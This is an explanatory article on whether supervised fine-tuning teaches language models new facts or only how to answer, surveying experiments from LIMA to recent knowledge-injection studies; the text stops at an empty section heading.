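# Whether supervised fine-tuning gives language models domain knowledge or only teaches them how to respond

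## How a language model acquires facts and how it is taught to answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a later and much shorter stage, it learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Developers often use SFT to adapt a general model to a field such as medicine or law, and another language model now often writes the answers.

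Researchers disagree about what SFT does. On one view, pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's facts and abilities, and SFT only teaches it how to respond. The strong form of this view is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a closely related view a dominant perspective. On the other view, SFT can teach a model new facts, which is what developers want when they fine-tune a model on last month's news. *MixSD* (2026), a paper on better ways of doing this, describes SFT as widely used for injecting new knowledge. The disagreement matters in practice because, if the first view is right, fine-tuning a model on medical data changes how it answers medical questions without adding to its medical knowledge.

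### Pre-training and the base model

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection pre-trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, computer code and scientific text, with many sources repeated. Nobody marks which sentences state facts. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns facts as a by-product, because it predicts the word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" better if its weights somehow hold "Ouagadougou".

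Language models seem to acquire facts gradually during pre-training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pre-training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised a fact's probability slightly, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Common facts therefore have an advantage, though *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and which it loses. The facts a model can produce from its weights, without consulting a document, are called its parametric knowledge.

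A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. It makes a poor assistant because it continues text, and an answer is only one of the things that can follow a question. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might set out theories of physics and cosmology instead, he said, because it was predicting how the request would continue if it were "text on a random webpage". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists other behaviours of base models, such as repeating the question or adding more questions. Adding questions is a reasonable prediction because web pages full of them, such as exam papers, are common, but it doesn't help someone who wants an answer. A wrong reply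 from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

In continued pre-training, developers resume next-token training on documents from a chosen field or language. NVIDIA did this for its Nemotron 3.5 Super model using about 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them in or about Indian languages and the rest from data used earlier in training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 10 percentage points on all five Indian-language tests.

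The line between these stages and SFT has blurred. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a trial in which NVIDIA gave a partly trained model another 100 billion tokens with legal material mixed in. The model's average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. The legal material included regulations and case summaries, but also question-and-answer exercises on contract clauses and court rulings. *EngGPT2* (2026) likewise describes training a base model on synthetic questions and answers, some of them made from university-level texts. Recent base models have thus often had a good deal of practice at answering questions before fine-tuning, so GPT-3 is a poor guide to how they respond.

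### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

SFT data consists of pairs: a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, which is a string of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ and so on up to the last, *y*_T. Training drives down a number called the loss. For one pair, in the form that *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

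where θ stands for the weights. In words: go through the answer token by token, take the probability that the model gives each token in light of the prompt and the answer so far, take logarithms, add them up and change the sign. A model that gave every answer token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that pre-training uses the same loss, at a much larger scale. In SFT the text is different, and the sum runs over the answer alone.

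Suppose a training answer reads "The usual dose is 15 mg." A base model that would probably continue with another question might give "The" a probability of 0.02, which adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If nothing in its weights points to the right dose, it might give "15" a probability of 0.05, which adds 3.0. The words in between are easy to predict and add perhaps 0.1 each. The loss does not separate learning to respond with an answer, which starts with "The", from learning the fact that the dose is 15 mg. Training pushes up a correct token's score in proportion to one minus the token's current probability, which is 0.98 for "The" and 0.95 for "15", so the two pushes are nearly equal.

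So the objective does not limit SFT to teaching behaviour. If SFT does teach only behaviour, one possible reason is repetition. When ten thousand training answers open in the same way, training reinforces that opening ten thousand times, whereas the dose of a particular drug may appear in only one example.

A falling loss also doesn't prove that a model has learned facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued pre-training three models on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia articles and questioned them after every pass through the text. The loss fell steadily, but factual recall went up and down, and in one model it peaked at 49% after the second pass and then declined. These models were trained to predict the next token in documents, but the loss has the same form in SFT. In a sixty-token answer where one token carries the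 fact, that token contributes only a small part of the total loss.

### Where the answers come from

At first, people wrote the example answers. For InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3, OpenAI hired contractors to write example answers to customers' prompts, as its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes. People still write some, but in many datasets a teacher model now writes most of the answers, and the model trained on them is called the student. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives a typical recipe, which is to keep the original prompts, replace the original answers with the teacher's, and train the student with the loss above.

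Developers change teachers as better ones appear. The makers of *Olmo 3* (2025) replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA took mathematics and science answers from Kimi K3, proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro and competitive programming from GLM-5.2. (Keeping the questions and changing the teacher also makes for a useful experiment on what students learn.)

A teacher model given only a question answers from its own parametric knowledge, mistakes included. Developers can also put a source document in the prompt, so that the facts come from the document and the teacher edits them. NVIDIA did this for finance. A teacher received passages from the official filings of large American companies and wrote the kind of question an analyst might ask, and further checks removed questions that could not be answered from the passages. However, training data built from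 documents need not be intended to store facts in the student. NVIDIA's teachers then solved the questions with search tools, and the student trained on the record of the search, which gave it practice in looking things up.

A model can also be fine-tuned on its own outputs, which is called self-distillation. Reflection used an earlier version of Beam to produce SFT examples on factual questions. About two thirds of the responses were admissions of not knowing, and one third were correct answers. The developers used Beam's own outputs because they wanted to show the model the limits of its knowledge, and other models have different limits. Such answers contain only facts that the earlier version could already produce.

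### What counts as knowing a fact

Whether SFT adds knowledge depends on how we define knowledge, and the workable definitions for language models are tests. The simplest is closed-book question answering, in which researchers ask a model factual questions without giving it documents or search, then count the correct answers.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that such a count hides too much. A model may correctly name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) but fail when asked where Oasis played its first gig, or the reverse, and a single question tests only one direction. They therefore use two definitions. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it when given either the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the crucial words, or the same passage followed by a question. A model *knows*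 a fact if it correctly answers all four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. Under both definitions, success on a task or question means being right in more than half of the attempts that the grader could clearly mark as right or wrong. They deliberately made the first standard lenient and the second strict. A fact that meets only the first is in the model's weights but hard to retrieve.

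Using a fact in reasoning requires more than reciting it. A model might state a drug's dose per kilogram in any wording but be unable to work out the dose for a child of 20 kg or notice that a prescription is ten times too high. Such a model has memorised a sentence about the drug, and a pharmacist would want more than that before saying it knew the dose.

### Three ways for a score to rise

When a model scores better after training, it may have stored a new fact. Training may instead have improved elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already knows, or it may only have improved the format of the answers so that a grader can find and accept them.

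A single accuracy score can reflect several kinds of improvement. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports a trial in which NVIDIA turned Wikipedia statements into short factual questions and added them to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's pre-training. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 40.24 to 50.16. The model may have learned new facts from the added questions. But Wikipedia is standard pre-training text, so the model may have already held those facts and become better at producing them on request. Some of the added questions were multiple-choice, so it may also have become better at answering in that format. NVIDIA wanted to know whether the data helped, so it didn't need to separate these effects.

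An invented example can help separate the three. Suppose the usual adult dose of a drug called morvadine is 15 mg a day. When a developer asks a base model for the dose, it continues with "What are the side effects of morvadine? Can I take it with food?" The grader marks this wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model on two thousand questions and answers about other drugs, none of which mentions morvadine, and asks again. This time the model replies "15 mg a day."

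The SFT data did not contain the dose, so SFT cannot have copied it into the weights. Whether the base model already had the fact can be tested with a better prompt, made up of a few questions about other drugs, each with its answer, followed by the question about morvadine. If the base model now answers 15 mg, the fact was already in the weights and easy to elicit, and SFT supplied only the format. If it doesn't, the model can be prompted with the opening of a package leaflet, or asked the question fifty times to see whether 15 mg appears more often than guessing would explain. If either test succeeds, the fact was in the weights but hard to elicit, and SFT made it easier.

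A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so a failure is weaker evidence of what it can do than a success. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested five base models on medical calculations, counting a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts was right. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score from 52% to 72% but lowered Smollm-3B's from 62% to 45%. Testing Smollm-3B only with examples would have underestimated its ability.

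To show that SFT stores new facts, a tester needs items known to be new to the model, such as a drug approved after the pre-training text was collected or an invented one. Prompting the base model is not enough. With the drug left out of the SFT data, the tester can measure how often the model gets a dose right by luck or by analogy with similar drugs. Adding the drug to the data and asking about it in new wording then shows whether the model has stored anything. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this approach with recent news, about which its base models answer almost no questions correctly before fine-tuning.

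Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, ran an experiment close to the morvadine case. They fine-tuned a model on codes from medical and biological catalogues, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. The model already followed instructions, so learning the answer format can explain little of their results. Before fine-tuning, they asked for each code fifty times and counted a fact as latent if at least one reply was right. That test would be too lenient for drug doses, which are easy to guess because they cluster on a few round numbers, but a lucky guess among nearly 19,000 disease-related codes is much less likely.

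After twenty passes through 800 of those codes, the model's accuracy on them had risen from 2.8% to 71.9%. It learned 98.4% of the codes that had been latent and 69.7% of the others. Most of the learned codes in the second group appear to be newly stored facts, although fifty wrong replies don't quite prove that a fact was absent. In a separate run, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes from a catalogue of gene functions and withheld another 400. Of the withheld codes that the model initially got wrong, it got 5.8% right after at least one of the twenty passes, more often when the fact was latent. That figure may overstate the effect, because a code counted even if the model got it right only once.

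## The view that fine-tuning only brings out what pre-training stored

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), a paper by researchers mostly at Meta, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training and that alignment only selects the "subdistribution of formats" in which the model answers users. Alignment here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including SFT. A subdistribution of formats is one of the many styles of writing in the pre-training text, such as sarcastic forum threads or patient answers to strangers' questions. On this view, SFT teaches the model to use the patient style by default.

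The words "almost entirely" allow for a model sometimes memorising a sentence from its fine-tuning data. On this view, such additions make up a tiny part of an assistant's knowledge, so a developer who wants a more knowledgeable model should work on pre-training.

### A thousand examples

If SFT mainly selects a manner of writing, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept the answers in the style of a helpful assistant.

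They then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with assistants available in April 2023. Crowd workers read two models' answers to each of 300 prompts and marked which was better, or that neither was. LIMA's answer was at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA 65B trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

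Training a smaller LLaMA on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Adding a few examples of a new kind did improve LIMA, which had been trained only on single exchanges and failed in 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After 30 dialogues were added to its training data, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model conversation from scratch.

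The human comparison measured which answers people preferred. Its percentages don't measure knowledge, because a crowd worker choosing between two travel itineraries is unlikely to check the train times. The content of LIMA's answers is a better argument for the view. When asked how to make shakshuka, the model produced a full recipe, and 1,000 training examples could hardly have supplied the content for that and every other answer in a 300-prompt test. Pre-training must have supplied nearly all of it. But Zhou and colleagues did not add new facts to the training data and test whether the model learned them, so their experiment can't settle whether SFT stores a fact when a developer wants it to.

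### Prompting in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues asked whether even 1,000 examples were necessary. They first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama-2-7B-chat generate answers, taking its most probable token each time. At every position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer.

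These are percentages of tokens, though, and two models could match on nearly every token of an answer about a drug and differ only on the dose. Stronger evidence is that most of the words carrying facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about a dog breed, were the base model's first choice.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, called URIAL, that makes a base model behave like an assistant without changing its weights. The prompt contains general instructions and three example questions with answers, totaling 1,011 tokens, and is the same for every user query. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5. With the prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's own fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with the prompt, and its tuned version scored 4.67. Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower with the prompt than its tuned version did (4.33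 against 4.47), but with a plain template it had scored only 2.90.

This is better evidence than LIMA about where the content comes from, because the weights are those of the base model and the prompt's examples, about a thieving friend, a police interrogation and renewable energy, don't help with most factual questions. In one case, the base Mistral-7B with the prompt correctly gave Facebook's new corporate name as Meta, while the fine-tuned version answered that Facebook had not changed its name. Lin and colleagues accepted, however, that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

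The prompt did less well in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried it on MT-Bench, a test in which each conversation has two turns and GPT-4 grades the replies out of ten. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with the prompt, against 8.99 for the tuned version, and Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 against 8.74. Much of the gap came from the second turn, where Llama-3-70B scored 5.09 and its tuned version 8.51. The prompt contains no example of a follow-up question. When the researchers extended its examples to two turns, the second-turn score of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

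Zhao and colleagues also found that the performance credited to the prompt came partly from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had made their models always take the most probable token and had penalised repetition. With those settings, one version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 with no examples, against 7.00 with the full prompt. This weakens the case for the prompt but supports the hypothesis, since the base model could already follow instructions rather well. When Zhao and colleagues used the same good examples either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, first-turn scores were almost identical, but fine-tuning did clearly better on the second turn.

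### Copying a stronger model's answers

A harder test is to try to make a model more capable with SFT. In early 2023 many developers thought they had done this by fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and they reported near parity with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, with ChatGPT as the teacher and GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) as the students. Most of the training data was a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had collected or posted online, and the researchers varied the amount from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

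About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, a student trained on 150 million tokens 81% of the time, and ChatGPT on a second attempt 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for that student.

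The students that had trained on the broad mixture were no more accurate than their base models, and sometimes less accurate, on exam questions, programming problems and a closed-book test called Natural Questions. In one example, a student explained a machine learning technique in the same format as ChatGPT, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was wrong throughout. The scores on Natural Questions were as follows.

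| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pre-training, and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to train the model to use knowledge it already has. They added that it may be best to keep new knowledge out of fine-tuning data, because answers that go beyond the base model's knowledge could train it to guess.

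The drop from 20 to 15 may reflect the format of the students' answers rather than a loss of knowledge. An answer on Natural Questions counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly, and a model that has just learned to write like ChatGPT may give "Frank Sinatra" within a whole paragraph. The researchers suspected that the conversational training data clashed with the benchmarks. The better evidence for the hypothesis is that the students did not improve on any of three quite different benchmarks.

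The last row of the table doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the view. ChatGPT wrote those 6,000 questions in the style of Natural Questions, with answers of a few words, and training on them closed more than half of the gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. The student model may have learned some new facts, but these would raise its score only where they happened to answer a test question. It seems more likely that the model improved through practice in giving short answers about the kind of thing that has a Wikipedia article, which would be elicitation and format. The experiment can't separate these causes, because nobody checked which test answers appeared in the training data or which the base model could already produce with better prompting.

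Gudibande and colleagues left open the possibility that imitation could add knowledge. But their fine-tuning data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of the base model's pre-training data, so they thought it unreasonable to expect it to close the gap with ChatGPT. They thought that matching ChatGPT in every area would require a dataset much closer in size to the pre-training data.

### Measuring how much has to be added

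All these arguments are weak in the same way, because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial". A thousand examples may seem few, but they are hard to compare with a prompt of 1,011 tokens or a change to 1% of the weights. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put all three on one scale by asking how long a computer program must be to do a task.

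A task *T* consists of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. For primary-school arithmetic, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a performance level δ, say 90% accuracy, is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that reaches it:

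$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

For word problems this number is presumably huge, since the program would have to cope with English as well as arithmetic. Now suppose that the program may use the weights θ of a language model, and that these don't count towards its length. Writing such a program as *P*_θ, the conditional complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

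The difference between the two numbers is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks the first number is large and the second is small, even at high performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the trade-off between length and performance rather than define "small", since any cut-off would be arbitrary.

No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. The researchers built such programs in three ways, one for each of the older arguments. The first kind of program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The second contains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and attaches them to the model. The third contains a prompt.

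Examples and prompts take up little room because the program uses the model itself to compress them. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability close to one takes almost none. The total is the same sum of negative logarithms as the SFT loss, calculated in base 2. A training example therefore takes fewer bits the more likely the model already was to write it, while a drug dose or catalogue number that the model can't predict is not compressed.

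The team tested three base models on English-to-French translation, on obeying instructions such as "use only lowercase", and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. With a bare prompt, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs added little. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

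A length of 151 kilobytes is about 1.2 million bits, which is room for at most some 24,000 facts at an assumed 50 bits each. That assumption is reasonable because in the synthetic data of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), all the details about one invented person, apart from the name, came to 47.6 bits. If the program stored compressed examples, it would hold fewer facts because much of the space would go on wording. If it stored an adapter with 16 bits per weight, it would hold about 75,000 weights. *Physics of Language Models* found that models could store about two bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and one bit after 100 times. At those rates the adapter would hold about 3,000 or 1,500 facts, although the rates come from models trained from scratch and may not carry over to adapters.

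Even 1,500 facts would be plenty for many specialised uses. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, for example, trained their model on 800 disease codes out of nearly 19,000. Picking out one code takes about 14 bits, so a bare list of the 800 would need roughly 1.4 kilobytes. That is a tiny addition by the measure of task complexity, yet most of those codes appear to have been new to the model. A short program is therefore evidence that the task measured needs little added information, but it doesn't rule out adding facts or establish that only format was added.

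The 545-byte program is stronger evidence for this view. The researchers' script for running a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If this program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, only about 650 bits were left for the prompt itself, or 13 facts at the same rate. Thirteen facts can't teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must already have been able to solve most of those problems.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from whether they are right. SFT on written solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters, and they found that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that SFT doesn't indicate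 which features of an answer matter, so the model has to absorb the irrelevant details as well. If so, SFT puts more into the weights than choosing a format would require. However, their starting model had already been through instruction tuning, and its pre-training data may have included similar problems.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared base models with finished assistants, and these results support the view less clearly. The base version of Olmo3-7B could reach 67.6% on GSM8K, against 1.1% for a model with random weights, so pre-training had made good performance possible. But it needed a program of about 5 million bits (some 600 kilobytes) to reach that score, and one of about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on following instructions. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, stopped improving on GSM8K only at 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of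 a complete new set of weights. After post-training, meaning SFT and the stages that follow it, both models were close to their best with programs of about 1.25 kilobytes.

The researchers interpret this as post-training making stored abilities easier to reach. That is reasonable, but the weights must now hold the information that the program no longer has to carry, and we can't tell from a program's length whether that information is new knowledge or a way of reaching old knowledge. The post-training data of both models included the GSM8K training problems and examples for the instruction-following test, which may explain part of the effect. Post-training has also become much larger since LIMA. The Olmo 3 family used about 45 billion tokens for it, 60,000 times as many as Zhou and colleagues' dataset, though still less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pre-training.

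### Changing only the output layer

Another way to define "superficial" is by where in the model a change takes place. A language model's stack of layers turns the prompt and the answer so far into a list of numbers, *h*. A final matrix, *W*, turns *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from a change to *W* alone. Such a change can make the model prefer "To find" to "##" at the start of a solution, but it can't alter how the earlier layers combine the numbers in the question.

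The researchers added an adjustment to *W* in a base model and froze all the other weights. They trained the adjustment to bring the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to the finished assistant's, given the same text. They used no outside answers, so that anything the base model gained would come from the assistant. The table gives the results for two sizes of Llama-2. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher is better for the other two scores. The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, counts answers that are both true and informative.

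| Model | Toxicity | Maths (GSM8K) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.77 | 0.037 | 0.34 |
| 7B base with new output layer | 0.00 | 0.140 | 0.66 |
| 7B assistant | 0.00 | 0.230 | 0.68 |
| 13B base | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.23 |
| 13B base with new output layer | 0.00 | 0.226 | 0.55 |
| 13B assistant | 0.00 | 0.324 | 0.71 |

Adjusting the models only at the output layer was enough for detoxification and safety. The rate of harmful replies to harmful requests fell to zero, from 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger. The adjusted models recovered on average 58% of the assistant's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. The fraction depends heavily on the model, since the same change in Mistral-7B recovered only about a quarter of the gain in maths.

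In one of the maths problems, setting out the steps as the assistant did corrected most of the base model's solution but not the final addition. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it set out the steps and got all three subtotals right, but added them up to $894. The assistant gave the correct total, $694.

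Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is more than superficial, which is true on their definition. But the remaining gap doesn't have to consist of new facts. Adding 204, 160 and 330 requires no fact that Llama-2 could have missed in pre-training, and a model might need changes in its middle layers to make proper use of the knowledge it already has. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a change in the last layer can bring out. They also found that this method gives neither short programs nor high scores. The programs are long because the output matrix of Llama-2 7B contains about 131 million numbers. A matrix that size has room for many facts, even though changing it counts as shallow in Chen and colleagues' sense.

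More recent work compares what models represent internally with what they answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a statement was true, including statements with a "not" in them. The probes did this almost perfectly for every model, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect what the probes found. Post-training corrected those answers. This is a very pure case of elicitation, because the base models already represented the right judgment and post-training connected it to their answers.

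Post-training can also weaken the connection between what a model represents and what it answers. When the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes separated the two well, but post-training on average made the models' answers less accurate. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as far as the representation of the text is concerned. They fit less well with the idea that tuning works mainly in the final layers, which earlier work cited in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* had identified as critical for following instructions. In the two models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, Laubrock traced the change in the authorship judgments to SFT and to weights in the early layers.

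## The view that fine-tuning can supply knowledge

On the rival view, a model can learn a fact from example answers the same way it learns a style. Its defenders accept that fine-tuning often fails to teach facts, but they blame the amount and form of the training data. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *From Style to Facts*, where they call the division between customising a model for a task and injecting knowledge into it "a distinction without a difference".

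### Ten tones and 259 articles

Their paper opens with two experiments that seem to show the opposite. Both used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model whose training data ended in November 2023. In one, the researchers took 1,500 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot and had a language model rewrite the chatbot's side in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic. For each tone, they fine-tuned Gemini on 500 to 700 of the rewritten exchanges. A separate model read ten replies to the same new prompt, one per tone, and matched them to the tones. It got 96.3% right, compared with the 10% expected from random matching.

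In the other experiment, they fine-tuned Gemini on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. They then asked it about facts that couldn't have been in its earlier training data, such as the heat index in the Philippine town of Iba on 28 April 2024 (53 °C). After forty passes through the articles, it answered 11% of the questions correctly.

Results like these underlie the common advice to fine-tune a model when showing it something is easier than telling it. But the tone and article experiments differ in several ways at once. A tone contains very little information (about 5 bits, by the paper's estimate), while the articles held hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone examples also resembled the test prompts, whereas the articles looked nothing like exam questions. Every exchange demonstrated the tone, but an article may give a heat index only once.

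### Varying one thing at a time

To separate these causes, the researchers invented facts about real but obscure subjects with short Wikipedia entries, fictional counterparts of those subjects, and personas for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger called Leif. Because the facts were invented, the model could not have learned them in pre-training. Some facts were numerical (a referee issued 317 yellow cards), some categorical (a fossil often turns up beside a certain trilobite) and some emotional (a baker feels deep satisfaction when her dough rises).

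Each run trained the model on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts. The training text was written as single questions and answers, longer conversations, Wikipedia-style articles, worked reasoning that used the fact along the way, or questions answered in character. Each format used about 10,000 characters of text per fact. The researchers ran six tests on each of about 700 tuned models, which the paper counts as roughly 4,000 experiments. They kept a test question only if a model with the relevant information in its prompt answered it correctly all five times.

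The format of the training text made a large difference. Training on question-and-answer pairs gave the best scores in the grid when the test also consisted of questions. Training on articles gave poor scores on all the tests, and question-and-answer pairs did better even when the test was to fill in missing words in an article. So training on articles partly explains the 11% in the opening experiment and the failure of other attempts at knowledge injection that used documents. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab suspect that a model struggles to recall a fact from the middle of a document when the question doesn't supply the text that led up to it.

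Further support comes from *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025), which trained models on the same facts using different tasks. The models retained 48% of the facts when trained to answer questions or fill in blanks, 20% when trained to convert text into a structured data format, and 17% when trained to translate. A model can translate a sentence about a drug dose by copying the number across, so translation gives it little practice in recalling the number.

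Numbers were harder to teach than categorical facts, especially from articles. The tuned models nearly always gave a number of the right order of magnitude, but their wrong answers were seldom close. One model said a legal campaign had 912 donors when it had 578. The researchers have no convincing explanation for this. Such errors would be a problem in medicine, because a nurse is less likely to notice a wrong dose if it is plausible. Emotional facts were at least as easy to teach as categorical ones, although a model could guess some of them without any training, such as that a baker is pleased when her dough rises.

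Accuracy also fell, roughly as a power law, as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training text in proportion and made more passes through it. How evenly the text covers the facts may also matter. *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, an earlier paper that fine-tuned GPT-4 on recent sporting events, found that generating more training text could raise accuracy and still leave some facts poorly covered. Since medicine or law involves far more than 4,000 facts, these results are evidence against using SFT to teach a whole field, even if it can teach a short list of facts.

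With other factors held equal, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab found no significant gap between how easily a model learned about a character it plays and how easily it learned about other subjects, such as a comb jelly. This result bears most directly on the claim that teaching style is no different from teaching facts. If style were easier to teach, a model might be expected to learn about its own character more easily. However, a typical persona fact was that Leif knows over 750 miles of hiking trails, and recalling that is much like recalling a referee's yellow cards. The comparison therefore shows that facts about a persona are no easier to teach than other facts. Only the opening experiment compared facts with style.

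The model did worst on multi-step reasoning. Its scores on the reasoning test were fairly low whatever the training format, although it could answer every question when the information was in its prompt. Training on worked reasoning helped most but weakened results on direct questions. One training example asks how many parliamentarians a High Commissioner to Australia might aim to meet in a four-year term, and the answer draws on an invented diplomat who met 107. Questions like this don't mention the diplomat, so the model may have failed some of them because it didn't recall the fact at all. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* and call it the "Knowing–Using Gap". In their experiments, models memorised new facts quickly, but their ability to reason with them developed later and remained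 weaker.

### From British English to the World Cup

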